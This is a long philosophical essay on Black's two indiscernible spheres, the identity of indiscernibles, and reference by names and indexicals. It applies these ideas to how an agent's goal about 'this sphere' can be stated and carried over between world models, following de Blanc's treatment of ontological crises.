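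He also concludes that, since nobody can identify one of several absolutely indiscernible particles now, nobody can re-identify it later, and the most we can establish is that there are still as many as before. This would be a serious problem for a goal that involves *keeping* a sphere polished. Re-identifying an iron sphere is less of a problem, because each sphere follows a continuous path that an inhabitant could trace without looking away. But the inhabitant would first have to be watching a particular sphere.

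The relation lets the agent describe some states of its world without names. "No sphere is dull" describes the state in which both are polished, and "no sphere is polished" describes the state in which neither is. "Some polished sphere is two miles from a dull one" is true in both of the remaining two states, one in which only Castor is polished and one in which only Pollux is. The agent's utility function gives these two states different numbers.

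## Deciding whether there is a fact about the number

If the agent lives on a ring that meets all three conditions for empirical equivalence, neither a test nor a count by relations will show whether there is one sphere or two, but one model might still be right and the other wrong.

Philosophers have defended at least five answers, which are easier to compare if we first describe the universe in a way that favours none of them. Hawley calls the neutral facts a "qualitative arrangement", which, as Muller reports, includes only facts that do not immediately settle what is identical to what or what is part of what. On the ring, it includes the fact that a walker who leaves a sphere and goes two miles in either direction arrives at a sphere exactly like it, but leaves out whether it is the same sphere. The five answers agree about the arrangement but disagree about what, if anything, to add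 to it.

### Two spheres, as a basic fact

Michael Della Rocca, whom Muller quotes, thinks that most philosophers now reject the Identity of Indiscernibles, chiefly because counterexamples like Black's are so plausible. On their view there are two spheres. Hacking objects that a description with one sphere would fit the same reality just as well. Adams gives two replies in *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity*.

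Hacking thought that K needed absolute space to prove that there were two drops. Adams's first reply, a geometrical one, is that he thinks K can manage with less. Places may depend entirely on objects, provided that some facts about the paths between objects are basic. Suppose it is a basic fact that a journey in one direction along a Euclidean straight line leads from a globe to an exactly similar globe. Then there are two globes, because a Euclidean straight line never returns to its starting point.

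This reply assumes that the same path can't be truthfully described both as a Euclidean straight line and as a straight line in a closed space. It also assumes that the shape of space doesn't depend on how many objects there are, or on which laws best explain simpler facts about them. These are large assumptions, and Adams, like Hacking, is inclined to reject them, though he admits he has only intuition to go on.

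The two rings are a further problem for a defender of two spheres, because both are flat and differ only in length. The defender would have to take the length of the loop as basic, along with the claim that the place two miles further on is a different place. But taking that claim as basic gives places a thisness, and the defender could just as well have given one to the spheres.

Adams's second reply does that. One universe has two globes and the other has one, and he asks, "Why can't that be a difference between possible realities in its own right?" He finds it extremely plausible that it is. On this view, the difference needs no explanation, and the distance between the globes only helps us imagine a case in which two things seem distinct although they share every qualitative property.

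Adams thinks the intuition is clearer if we imagine standing on one of the globes, with our exact twins on the other. "This globe is not that one" then seems to state a fact, even if we could never describe a difference between the globes. But an agent on the two-mile ring can also point at its feet, point straight ahead, and say the same words. There the sentence makes sense but is false. So the intuition shows that the sentence is intelligible, but not which ring the agent is on.

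In a footnote, Adams says he is inclined to think, as Leibniz did, that physical objects are ultimately a matter of how things appear to perceivers. He therefore doubts that the thisnesses of physical objects are basic, but he has no such doubt about those of sentient beings and mental events. So he would be more confident that the agent and its twin are two than that the spheres are two.

### Twins who almost match

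Adams also has an argument for people who lack the intuition. It goes from two things that almost match to two that match exactly:

1. There could be a universe with two iron globes, one of which contains a small chemical impurity. Nobody disputes this, because the impurity distinguishes them.
2. A slight change in colour or chemical composition makes no difference to whether two objects can stand in a given spatial relation.
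3. So there could also be a universe with two globes in the same relation and no impurity. These globes share all their qualitative properties.

Adams then gives a version that depends on minds instead of distances. He imagines a twin whose life matches his own in every respect but one. On one night when they are both 27, a dragon chases each of them in a nightmare. His has ten horns and his twin's has seven. Neither pays much attention to the number or remembers it for long. Call this possible world w. The argument runs as follows:

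1. In w, Adams and his twin are two people, since their dreams differ.
2. Both could still have existed if Adams's dragon had had only seven horns and nothing else had changed, apart from details causally connected with the horns. Call this world w′.
3. If two people are distinct in one possible world, they are distinct in every world where both exist. So they are distinct in w′.
4. In w′ they have matching lives. They must also match in what *could* have happened to them, so the twin, like Adams, must be someone who could have dreamed of ten horns. This requires a third possible world, w″, in which the twin has the ten-horned dragon and Adams the seven-horned one.
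5. So two people could share all their qualitative properties.

Adams supports steps 2 and 4 by considering the twins at 22, before anything has distinguished them. They are already two people then, and that cannot depend on something that has not happened yet. So they would still have been two if their dreams had never differed, and at 22 it is still open which of them will have which dream. Adams acknowledges that w cannot be completely deterministic, since the twins' histories match until the dreams and then diverge.

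The same reasoning applies to the spheres. Suppose a patch of rust appears by chance on one sphere on Tuesday and never on the other. On Tuesday there are clearly two spheres. Someone who holds the Identity of Indiscernibles can say that there were also two on Monday, because one of them was going to rust. But suppose an identical Monday is followed by no rust and no other difference, ever. The defender of the principle has to say that there was only one sphere on this Monday, so the number of spheres on Monday depends on what happens later.

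I think this is the best argument for two spheres, but it proves less than it seems to. It requires laws under which rust can appear on one sphere and not the other, and under such laws the two ring descriptions are not empirically equivalent. If the laws make paired places match, no rusty Tuesday can follow. Adams can reply that a breach of the laws is still logically possible, but a Monday that such a Tuesday could follow might then differ from ours in its laws. (This escape is not open to someone who thinks that laws merely summarise everything that happens, since two exactly similar Mondays could then belong to universes with different laws.)

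The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a different objection, from Gonzalo Rodriguez-Pereyra. He argues that either Adams has too little support for the step from almost matching to exactly matching, or he doesn't need the almost-matching pair. The step is not valid in general, since two points of space can be as close together as you like but cannot be zero distance apart and still be two points. To justify the step for the globes, we need a principle that lets us remove the impurity and leave everything else as it was. But such a principle would work just as well if one globe had a mountain on it, so the globes need not have been nearly alike to begin with.

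An opponent can also reject the principle and say that without the speck there would have been only one sphere. Then a universe with a speck has about twice as much iron as the corresponding universe without one. That is odd, but it doesn't imply that cleaning a sphere could destroy half the iron in the universe. If someone scraped the speck off, the spheres would still differ, because only one would have had a speck.

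### One sphere in two places

John O'Leary-Hawthorne answered in 1995 that Black's universe contains one sphere, which is in two places at once. He was defending the bundle theory, on which an object consists entirely of its properties. If properties are universals, the same roundness is present in everything round, and two objects with the same properties would have the same constituents. Many philosophers conclude that they would be one object, so Black's spheres seem to refute the theory. O'Leary-Hawthorne points out that a universal can be wholly present in several places, and he argues that a bundle of universals can be too.

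Unlike the two-sphere answer, this explains why nothing distinguishes "the spheres". It also gives a reply to Adams. In *Back to Black*, Calosi and Varzi have B object that there must be two spheres because, although they match, they might have differed. A answers with David Lewis's counterpart theory, on which "this sphere could have had a speck of rust" means that a sufficiently similar sphere in some other possible world has one. The single sphere in Black's universe can have two such counterparts in one world, one rusty and one clean, but it does not follow that Black's universe contains two spheres. This blocks step 3 of the dream argument, which assumed that the people in w′ were the same people as in w.

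The difficulty with the one-sphere redescription becomes clearer when B moves on to larger numbers of things. On that view, if all water molecules were exactly alike, relations included, a universe with a drop of water and one with an ocean would both contain a single molecule. Likewise, a gold leaf and a golden mountain would contain the same number of gold particles. A replies that we must separate the number of things from the amount of stuff, since the gold in the mountain is more widely present. A similar difficulty, which Calosi and Varzi say Hawley inspired, concerns weight. If the sphere here is the sphere there, the two together make up only that one sphere, because adding a thing to itself gives only that thing. But together they are not spherical, and they ought to weigh twice as much as the one sphere.

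B's last example has two universes, each containing only one quark of each of the six kinds and one electron. Each particle is in one place in the first universe and in a great many places in the second. A, who does not believe that places exist independently, explains this difference by saying that in the second universe each particle is at various distances from itself. B allows A only the neutral statement that, for example, a Charm quark is at a distance from a Charm quark, which fits a universe with many Charm quarks equally well.

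B then holds A to a concession from Black's dialogue, that duplicating everything makes no verifiable difference. By that standard, the two universes of seven particles do not differ either. A gives in, and it follows that a sphere in two places is no different from a sphere in one place. B says they are "back to day one".

A gave in too easily. "A Charm quark is at a distance from a Charm quark" contains no names and is true of the second universe but false of the first. The Identity of Indiscernibles so gives A no reason to treat the two universes as one, and A could have withdrawn the old concession instead. The objection works against Black's A, who thinks that a difference nobody could verify is no difference, but it is much weaker against a bundle theorist who doesn't think this. That leaves B's earlier complaint that every name-free truth about one sphere in two places is equally true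 of two spheres.

### One scattered object without parts

Hawley offers defenders of the Identity of Indiscernibles another reply. Black's universe might contain a single object that fills both spherical regions and has no parts. The object is not a sphere and has no spheres inside it. Muller calls this the "Summing Defence" because the object replaces what we would otherwise call the sum of the two spheres.

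Such an object can weigh as much as two spheres, and it is not at a distance from itself, so Hawley avoids the bundle theorist's problems with weight and location. But the object must be spread over separate regions and still have no parts. Adams's impurity makes this harder to accept. If one region contained a speck, nearly everyone would say that there were two spheres. Hawley's defender would have to say either that the speck gives the object parts, or that an object without parts can be pure iron in one region and impure in another. Hawley does not insist on her proposal. She argues that no response to cases like Black's, including her own, is entirely satisfactory, and that some of the positive arguments for the Identity of Indiscernibles fail too.

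O'Leary-Hawthorne's sphere and Hawley's object are each in two regions that match as exactly as Black's spheres do. If the Identity of Indiscernibles applies to regions too, there is only one region, and both answers become the one-sphere description with a ring two miles round. If regions are exempt, two things can share all their qualitative properties, and it is unclear why spheres should be different. The same problem affects a proposal by Anthony Shiver, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. He treats objects as sums of their properties, and counts two spheres that differ in location and a third, with no location, made up of the properties the two share.

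### No fact beyond the description

On this view, the qualitative arrangement is complete. The one-sphere and two-sphere descriptions are two ways of describing it, and the number of spheres depends on which description we use.

On the rings we can say exactly what differs between the reports. Suppose a walker leaves a sphere and makes k trips of two miles, counting trips to the east as positive and trips to the west as negative. All the descriptions agree that the walker then arrives at a sphere exactly like the first. They disagree about when it is the *same* sphere:

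- With one sphere on a two-mile ring, it always is.
- With two spheres on a four-mile ring, it is when k is even.
- With N spheres on a ring 2N miles round, it is when k is a multiple of N.
- In an endless row, it is only when k is 0.

If there is no fact about the number, each of these is a rule for using the words "same sphere". "There is exactly one sphere" and "there are exactly two" then contradict each other no more than "it is 0 degrees" in Celsius and "it is 32 degrees" in Fahrenheit. A defender of two spheres will say that your choice of rule doesn't determine whether you have returned to the same sphere.

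Hacking is the usual source for this view, though he claims only that imaginary universes cannot settle the Identity of Indiscernibles, and leaves open that something else might. Adams reads him as denying that there is any objective fact about the number. That reading is natural because Hacking treats the Identity of Indiscernibles as a principle about descriptions. On his account, Leibniz *could not* describe a world that broke the laws of logic, and *would not* describe one that contained two indiscernible things, which is a restriction he places on himself.

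The view has some support from physics. In *The ontological identity of empirical indiscernibles*, Spekkens (2019) examines the principle that if a theory allows two scenarios to differ in what exists although no observation could distinguish them, we should replace it with one on which the scenarios are the same. He traces the principle to Leibniz and argues that it was important in Einstein's work. Applied to the rings, it favours a theory that describes which spheres a walker meets without specifying how many there are. But the principle is a rule for constructing theories, so a good record in physics gives us reason to doubt that there is a hidden number without proving that there is none.

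If there is no fact about the number of spheres, there is none about how much iron the universe contains or how long the ring is. That may be tolerable, but it is harder to accept that there is no fact about how many people there are. If the agent is in pain, there may be one person in pain, or two, or a thousand, depending on which ring we choose to describe. A defender of this view can reply that we learned to count sufferers from cases in which they differ, at least in their surroundings, and that we should not trust the habit where nothing differs. I doubt this will persuade anyone who shares Adams's conviction about minds.

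### If one sphere turned to gold

A fifth answer separates the two descriptions by what would happen if something changed. Suppose a miracle turned one sphere to gold. If there is only one sphere in a closed space, every sphere a walker could reach would then be gold. If there are two, an iron sphere would remain two miles away. These conditionals are true or false whether or not the miracle ever happens, so there are two possibilities even if the spheres match forever.

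One difficulty is that nothing could direct the miracle to one sphere, because any cause that bears the same relations to both, even a god, would change both. We can avoid this by using chance. Suppose the spheres are radioactive, and by an enormous fluke their atoms always decay at the same moments. They never differ, but one could easily have decayed before the other. The argument then works, but it again relies on independent chance events, under which the one-sphere and two-sphere descriptions were never empirically equivalent. If instead the laws make the decays match, the conditional statement about gold describes a breach of the laws, and nothing in the universe shows whether it is true. Its defender would have to accept it as basic, which is no better than accepting the number of spheres as basic.

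If an iron sphere remained after the miracle, L could reply that there had been one sphere until then and that it divided at that moment, as L's drop of water did. That commits L to a law that allows a sphere to divide when something happens to it. L can therefore keep one sphere, but only by adding a possibility of division that explains the remaining sphere as a second sphere would.

In one respect this answer is better than Adams's, because it doesn't need thisness. If a miracle turned one of the two spheres to gold, someone who believes that qualitative facts fix all the facts would say there was only one possibility, a gold sphere two miles from an iron one, rather than one where Castor changed and another where Pollux did. They would also say that Adams's worlds w and w″ are the same world. This view is consistent with there being two spheres because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of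 Philosophy points out, "there are two things that share all their qualitative properties" is itself a qualitative statement, since it names nothing. Alexander Roberts has argued that the view can't be combined with there being two such spheres, given some assumptions about which combinations of properties are possible, but the encyclopedia notes that not everyone will accept those assumptions.

### Why not twenty?

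Anyone who accepts two indiscernible spheres has to say why there aren't more. In 2005 Della Rocca revived A's worry about the twenty hands by asking why there aren't twenty spheres in the same place, where we thought there was one. They would share all their qualitative properties and always move together. Nearly everybody thinks this is absurd. But if Castor and Pollux can be two without any qualitative difference, the lack of a qualitative difference among the twenty is no reason to count them as one. Della Rocca concludes that we should accept the Identity of Indiscernibles, which rules out both the twenty spheres and Black's two.

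The obvious reply is that Castor and Pollux are two miles apart, while the twenty spheres are in one place, and things of the same kind cannot share a place. Della Rocca asks why they can't. After Robin Jeshion criticised the argument, he insisted in *The identity of indiscernibles and the articulability of concepts* that features of our concepts of an object and of a region of space themselves need explaining. He relies on a version of the principle of sufficient reason, on which every fact has an explanation. If two things have no qualitative difference, nothing explains why they are two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle has to be a strong one, and Della Rocca realises that many philosophers will not accept it.

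Leibniz had similarly argued that God would have no reason to put one of two matching things here and the other there, rather than the reverse. That argument fails for Black's universe if places depend on objects, because with only two simple objects and no independent places, God would have no reverse arrangement to choose.

Zach Thornton, whom the encyclopedia also cites, offers a less demanding explanation, on which two things are two because they *could* differ qualitatively, even if they never do. This fits Adams's twins and the radioactive spheres, but it does not obviously exclude the twenty, since someone who believes in them may add that one of them could have been elsewhere.

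Della Rocca's question is harder to answer on the rings, because twenty spheres there need not share a place and a ban on sharing places no longer helps. Anyone who says it is a basic fact that there are exactly two spheres has to accept that there might just as well have been twenty and that nobody could have noticed.

The agent's answer should therefore depend on the laws of its universe. If they allow independent chance events at paired places, one sphere and two spheres are different possibilities, and the agent can gather evidence about which is actual. If the laws force paired places to match, Adams's point about time and the argument from gold both lose their support, and only intuition supports a basic number. For iron spheres under such laws, the view that there is no fact about the number seems to me the best of the five, because the others add something to the arrangement that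 makes no difference to what happens. I am less sure that this view is right about the agent and its twin.

| Answer | How many spheres are there? | Do the two descriptions state different facts? |
|---|---|---|
| A basic number (Adams) | Two in Black's universe, with nothing further to explain it | Yes, even if nobody could find out which is true |
| One sphere in two places (O'Leary-Hawthorne) | One | Yes. The two-sphere description has a sphere too many, and the one-sphere description has a place too few |
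| One scattered object (Hawley) | None, only an object without parts that fills two spherical regions | Yes, and neither is right, since both contain spheres |
| No fact beyond the description (Hacking, as Adams reads him) | No number apart from a choice of description | No |
| What would happen if one sphere changed | Two if an iron sphere would remain when one turned to gold, otherwise one | Yes, because different conditional statements are true |

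## Working out which sphere "this sphere" means

The agent wants to keep "this sphere" polished, but any description it can give without using names fits both spheres or neither. Whether the word "this" picks out just one of them depends on who uses it and from where. A philosopher might use it while imagining Black's universe from outside, a visitor after entering that universe, and an inhabitant while standing on one sphere with a twin on the other.

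### A philosopher outside the universe

In Black's dialogue, A begins a sentence with "Consider one of the spheres, a", and B interrupts to ask which one. A says that either will do, and that asking "Which?" is as foolish as asking it when told to take any book off the shelf. B thinks this is a poor analogy, because B knows how to take a book off a shelf but not how to identify one of two spheres that match in every respect. "Any book" doesn't name a particular book either, but you can single one out by taking hold of it, which a philosopher outside the universe can't do with a sphere.

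A then asks B to imagine that somebody has called one sphere "a". B agrees that an observer could enter, see a sphere on the left and name it "a", but won't let A use the name when nobody has entered. B says A might as well define "a" as the sphere that the first person to arrive with red paint would mark. B compares this to talking about the first daisy on the lawn that a child would pick if a child came along, which does not distinguish any daisy now, and tells A, "You are just pretending to use a name."

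The spheres are a harder case than the daisies. On a real lawn there may well be a daisy that the child would pick, such as the one nearest the gate. But neither sphere is the one that a visitor would mark, because for every way someone could arrive and mark Castor, the half-turn gives an equally possible way to arrive and mark Pollux.

When A asks B to think of any one sphere, B replies that you can name a spider in the garden if you catch it or describe it uniquely, but you can't pick one out just by thinking. B compares A to mathematicians who expected the Axiom of Choice to choose things for them. The axiom guarantees that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function that selects one member from each, but it doesn't specify one. For two spheres we don't need the axiom, since there are two such functions, one selecting Castor and one selecting Pollux, but choosing between the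 functions is as hard as choosing between the spheres.

Finally, A introduces the traveller who names the spheres Castor and Pollux, and B accepts this as long as A doesn't use the names. A protests that the traveller's arrival can't have created the property of being two miles from Castor, so it must have existed already, even if nobody could name it. B answers, "You can't speak, but you won't be silent."

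B's reply is witty, but it addresses what A can say, when A's claim was about what exists. B has shown that nobody outside the universe can single out a sphere by describing it, catching it or thinking about it. It doesn't follow that there is nothing to single out, because a thisness might exist without a name.

B's ban also covers the names in the agent's utility function, where they matter more than they did in the argument from distance. The function gives different scores to "only Castor polished" and "only Pollux polished", and swapping those scores gives a second function. A philosopher outside the universe can write down both functions but can't say which is the agent's.

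### Naming a sphere at random

B assumes that nobody can name a thing without first picking it out in some way. Breckenridge and Magidor argue in *Arbitrary Reference* that we can fix a name's reference arbitrarily, so that it refers to one ordinary thing although nobody can know which. On their view, when a mathematician writes "let n be an arbitrary number", n refers to a particular number, such as 58 or 2,345,043.

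Suppose Jill says, "Let Pierre be an arbitrary Frenchman." Breckenridge and Magidor hold that "Pierre" refers to one particular Frenchman, even though nothing about Jill's behaviour, her brain or her surroundings makes it refer to him and not another, and no other fact explains why it does. On their view, two possible worlds could match in everything except what words refer to, and "Pierre" could refer to Jacques Chirac in one and Nicolas Sarkozy in the other. This contradicts the common view that the way people use words determines what the words refer to, which they regard as probably the most compelling objection to their account. They compare our ignorance of who Pierre is to our ignorance of how a coin will land before anyone tosses it. Nothing in the present state of the world determines how the coin will land, so nobody can know.

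Their main evidence comes from ordinary proofs. Suppose somebody loves everybody. Call that person John, and let Jane be an arbitrary person. John loves Jane, so somebody loves Jane, and since Jane was arbitrary, everybody has somebody who loves them. Each line seems meaningful and true, which is hard to explain if "John" and "Jane" refer to nobody. Not knowing who Jane is even helps, because it keeps us from relying on anything peculiar to her.

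Breckenridge and Magidor apply the idea to two exactly similar spheres, which they put in the same place, and to the two square roots of −1. Mathematicians call one root i and the other −i, although no description tells them apart. Exchanging i and −i everywhere is a swap symmetry of the complex numbers, since it leaves every algebraic truth unchanged. Breckenridge and Magidor are reluctant to say that "i" fails to refer, because so many true statements contain it, but they grant that someone might explain those truths in another way. B could say that the statements are true because they would hold whichever root "i" named. This wouldn't help the agent, whose goal is to keep one sphere polished while the other goes dull, since nobody has a goal like that about i and −i.

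Haze (2016), in *A Counterexample to the Breckenridge-Magidor Account of Instantial Reasoning*, objects by considering things that nobody has ever referred to. Some of them are smaller than London. Let O be one of those. Then O is smaller than London, so something is smaller than London. The reasoning is fine, but if "O" refers to the object, then somebody has referred to it, and a line of the proof is false. The same difficulty applies to Black's spheres, which B insists have no names. If "let a be one of the spheres that nobody has referred to" picked out a sphere, somebody would have referred to that sphere, and the description would be false of it.

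Breckenridge has also rejected the joint account, and argues in *Existential Instantiation, Arbitrary Reference and Supposition* that the name in such a proof refers to something that is only *supposedly* of the right kind. That seems closer to what a philosopher does with Black's universe, where the spheres are only supposed.

Even if arbitrary reference is possible, it might not be possible with Black's spheres. Breckenridge and Magidor claim only that some such stipulations succeed. In one of their examples, Alice sees two bottles in front of her and decides to call an arbitrary one "Jake". A critic who thinks that speakers can name only what they have seen could accept this example but deny that the philosopher can name one of the spheres, since the philosopher has seen neither.

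In the two-sphere description, the philosopher's goal about "this sphere" has definite content only if Breckenridge and Magidor are right and their view extends to this case. Even then, nobody could discover that content, so if one sphere became dull, the philosopher could never learn whether it was the one that mattered. This difficulty doesn't arise in the one-sphere description, because "the iron sphere" fits exactly one thing.

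### A visitor who sees one sphere on the left

Suppose a visitor appears midway between the spheres, with one on her left and the other on her right. She can point to the one on the left and say "this sphere", and "the sphere on the visitor's left" now fits only one of them. The universe is no longer symmetrical, because a half-turn would leave her facing the other way. (This depends on her having a front and a back. If she had a face on both sides of her head and the rest of her body matched, the half-turn would carry her onto herself, and each sphere would be on the left of one of her faces.)

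A complains that if an observer's presence always changes the universe, nothing unobserved is observable, and adds that the spheres themselves won't have changed. B denies that observing something always changes it, but says these spheres will change because they will have new relations. They are partly arguing about the word "change". When a woman has her first child, her brother becomes an uncle even if nothing happens to his body. In the same way, the visitor's arrival leaves the iron as it was but makes a new description true of one sphere and false of the other.

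Once the visitor has named the left-hand sphere Castor, she can say truly that Castor was two miles from Pollux last year, when nobody could have told them apart. This gives A most of what A wanted, since she doesn't create the spheres' spatial properties by naming them. But A still isn't entitled to make that claim about Castor, though the visitor is.

The visitor's goal is definite in both descriptions. On the four-mile ring, "Castor" and "Pollux" refer to different spheres, and she wants the one she pointed at to stay polished. On the two-mile ring they are two names for one sphere, so she can't point at the wrong one. She can find out which ring she is on because she has no duplicate. If she stands far enough to the side that no sphere blocks her view and looks along the ring, she will see her own back, two miles away on the short ring or four miles away on the long one.

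So the visitor can use "this sphere" to refer to one of the spheres, but her arrival has removed the symmetry that created the puzzle. B could fairly say that her goal is about a different universe.

### An inhabitant with a twin

The agent doesn't disturb the symmetry, because it has a twin on the other sphere. Adams uses this arrangement in *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity* to support the view that there are two spheres, but it also shows how "this" can refer to one of them even though no description picks out just one.

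The philosopher David Kaplan calls words such as "I", "here" and "this" indexicals, in terminology that *Kaplan on Demonstratives* explains. The meaning of an indexical is a rule, and what the word refers to depends on both the rule and the circumstances in which somebody uses it. For "this", those circumstances usually include the speaker pointing at something.

The agent and its twin point down at the same moment, say the same words and follow the same rule, but the agent refers to Castor and the twin to Pollux. They share every belief they could state in purely qualitative terms. If each says "this sphere is polished", they are talking about different spheres, so they neither disagree nor repeat each other.

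The agent's word refers to Castor because the agent is standing on Castor and pointing at it, so the reference is not arbitrary in Breckenridge and Magidor's sense. The agent has also singled out a sphere by the standard B applies to spiders.

This also answers Elgin's argument that whatever fixes a name on one of two objects must distinguish them. The agent's contact with Castor distinguishes the spheres, but only by a relation to this particular agent, which is not a qualitative difference. The twin has exactly the same sort of contact with Pollux. The spheres can therefore share all their qualitative properties even though each has someone standing on it who can refer to it.

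The agent also couldn't get its knowledge of "this sphere" from a description. Adams, who credits the point to John Perry, says that you might know many facts about Gerald Ford without knowing that the man disappearing over the hill in a golf cart is Ford. Likewise, the agent could study a complete map of the two-sphere universe, with the spheres labeled Castor and Pollux, and still not know which one it was standing on.

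The agent's goal is definite when it is formed, but it can be understood in two ways. It might be to polish whichever sphere is underfoot, wherever the agent goes. Or it might be to polish the sphere that was underfoot when the agent adopted the goal. Suppose the agent walks two miles east. In the two-sphere description, it arrives on Pollux while its twin arrives on Castor. An agent that cares about Castor must now rely on its twin to polish it. The twin will do so, because it has the corresponding goal about Pollux, reasons in the same way and polishes whenever the agent does.

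In the one-sphere description there is one speaker and one sphere to refer to. The agent's walk brings it back to the sphere where it started, so its goal is definite on either understanding, and the sphere to polish is the same on both.

If there is no fact about the number of spheres, "this sphere" still refers to the sphere underfoot when the agent speaks. It also refers to the sphere ahead if we describe the universe as having one sphere, but not if we describe it as having two. This makes no practical difference as long as the universe stays symmetrical, because the sphere underfoot and the sphere ahead are either both polished or both dull.

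### Whether an exact duplicate would do

Suppose instead that the laws allow the spheres to differ, and that one morning Castor is dull and Pollux is polished. Pollux is now exactly as Castor was yesterday. An agent that wanted Castor polished might be satisfied with this, depending on what it valued about Castor.

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something of greater value could replace them. He distinguishes valuing something as the particular valuable thing it is from valuing it merely for the value that resides in it. He also discusses valuing something because of its special relation to you. In his example, which Nebel (2021) quotes in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, someone happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks this person wrongly treats the original as a mere "vessel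 of aesthetic value".

An agent that values only shine and roundness can accept a polished Pollux in place of a polished Castor. An agent that values Castor as a particular thing cannot, because it would still be missing something even if Pollux were perfect. An agent that cares about Castor because it has always lived there would also object to the substitution, but its twin has the same reason to care about Pollux.

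Black's spheres are in one way a cleaner test than the statue. The new statue is better, so Cohen has to say how much extra value would justify replacing the old one. Exact duplicates are equally valuable, so if the agent still prefers Castor, the preference can only be for that particular sphere or for the agent's own relation to it.

Nebel agrees with Cohen that we shouldn't care about such things only for their value, but he doubts that this alone gives us a reason to refuse a replacement. He imagines someone who treasures one of Princess Diana's dresses and loses it while acquiring another of her dresses that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. It isn't obvious to him that this person has more reason for regret than if the dresses had been merely useful. Someone can accept the second dress without caring only about the dresses' value.

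According to Quigley's *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024), Samuel Scheffler makes a similar point about a painter called Jill. She is interested in painting new works, not in maximising the total value of art, and she has no particular interest in preserving paintings. Quigley adds that Jill might even destroy one of her own paintings to make another that she knows will be worse.

Nebel's objection to Cohen is a good one if Cohen means to derive the bias from the distinction alone. But it doesn't undermine the distinction, which is all the agent needs. Cohen has to show that we have *reason* to prefer the original, whereas whoever gives the agent its goal only has to decide whether a duplicate will do. The objection does imply, though, that telling the agent to value Castor for its own sake wouldn't settle whether a duplicate will do.

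Quigley explains the bias by saying that people become attached to the things that make up their lives and find it painful to lose them. This is a reason to favour an object that somebody is attached to over one that nobody is. Attachment can explain why the agent prefers Castor, but it can't show that Castor matters more than Pollux, since the twin is just as attached to Pollux.

The agent's utility function settles which sphere "this sphere" means, because it ranks "only Castor polished" above "only Pollux polished", even though the spheres are duplicates. An agent that cared only about qualities would assign those two states the same utility. Both agents could still agree about "both polished" and "neither polished", so choices between symmetric states would not show which goal an agent had.

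## Translating the goal between the two descriptions

Suppose an agent using the two-sphere model wants Castor polished, then switches to the one-sphere model, which has no state in which one sphere shines and the other is dull. *Embedded Agency* (2019), on agents that are part of the world they model, describes ontological crises as cases in which the objects we value turn out not to be part of better models. This switch is an odd case, because the new model still contains the iron and leaves out only the difference between one sphere and the other. An agent that switches the other way starts out wanting "the sphere" polished, but its new model contains two spheres.

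De Blanc's remedy is to derive the new goal from the old one. Before anyone turns the agent on, a programmer writes a utility function for one model that people understand, and a program translates that function into every other model the agent might come to believe.

### De Blanc's map between models

To score a state of the new model, de Blanc finds the states of the old model that it most resembles and uses their scores. Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one and U the old utility function. He looks for a map φ from states of O₁ to states of O₀, and gives each new state s the score U(φ(s)). The map runs from new to old because only the old states have scores. It may also assign probabilities to several old states. If φ takes s to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3, the score of s is 0.7 times the first state's score plus 0.3 times the second's.

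He wants φ to depend only on how the models work, so renaming the states should make no difference. If the models are isomorphic, meaning they are the same model under different labels, φ should pair each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should come close to doing this.

To find such a map, he adds a second one that runs from old to new and tests the two together:

1. Start in a state of the new model, translate it into the old model, work out there what an action would do, and translate the result back. This should agree with what the new model predicts directly.
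2. Do the same starting from the old model.
3. Check that each model, with the help of the maps, predicts the observations that the other one does.

He measures each disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and adds up the results. A program then searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and stays put if it tries to step past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. He says the agent should plainly still go to the right end or perhaps, much less plausibly, stop one step short of it.

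His program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It got stuck at several different maps, and he reports the best of ten runs. That map matched the ends of the long corridor to the ends of the short one, and the locations next to the ends to their counterparts. The middle location had no counterpart, so the map divided it between the two inner locations, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end kept its score of 1 and every other location got 0, as he had hoped.

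De Blanc observes that going from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is true of the short corridor, whose inner locations return to themselves with probabilities of about 0.85 and 0.86, but it is an overstatement for the long one, whose middle location returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28. This does not affect an agent that wants to stand at the right end. But if the agent wanted to stand at the second location from the left, the same map would give the middle of the long corridor a score of about 0.5. Nothing in the goal makes the middle half as good as the second location. The score is about 0.5 only because the map splits the middle about evenly between two matches.

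De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and says that it covers only finite models and takes too much computing for large ones. He leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors change, when the models divide time differently, or when they are continuous. He also wonders whether, instead of using separate models, we could give the agent one large model with scores for only some of its states and let it extend them to the rest. On the ring, that would mean giving it scores for the states in which the spheres match and letting it work out the others.

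Some recent work doesn't address this problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, keeps the agent's world model fixed and sets model revision aside as a complication. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) lets an agent revise her causal model, but it represents her utility as a special variable and suggests it is reasonable to assume that she can find out its value whatever else she observes. An agent that wants Castor polished may not be able to find this out. If one sphere is dull and the agent has lost count of its trips round the ring, it doesn't know whether its goal has been met.

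De Blanc mentions AIXI as a theoretical agent that never faces the crisis because it pursues only a reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to pursue any continuous utility function. But if that function scores only the agent's own history of actions and observations, the agent still can't favour Castor over Pollux when both would produce the same history.

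### From two spheres to one

De Blanc doesn't discuss Black's universe. The application to the rings, with its rules and numbers, is this reference's own.

The agent is again on Castor, on the four-mile ring, with its twin on Pollux. The two-sphere model still has four states, and the one-sphere model has two.

A goal in the two-sphere description has only one possible translation into the one-sphere description. Only "both polished" looks the same to the agent as the one-sphere state "polished", and only "neither polished" looks the same as "dull". The goal of keeping Castor polished scores 1 in "both polished" and 0 in "neither polished", so its translation scores 1 in "polished" and 0 in "dull". The goal of keeping Pollux polished has the same scores in those two states, so agents with these different goals end up with the same goal after the switch.

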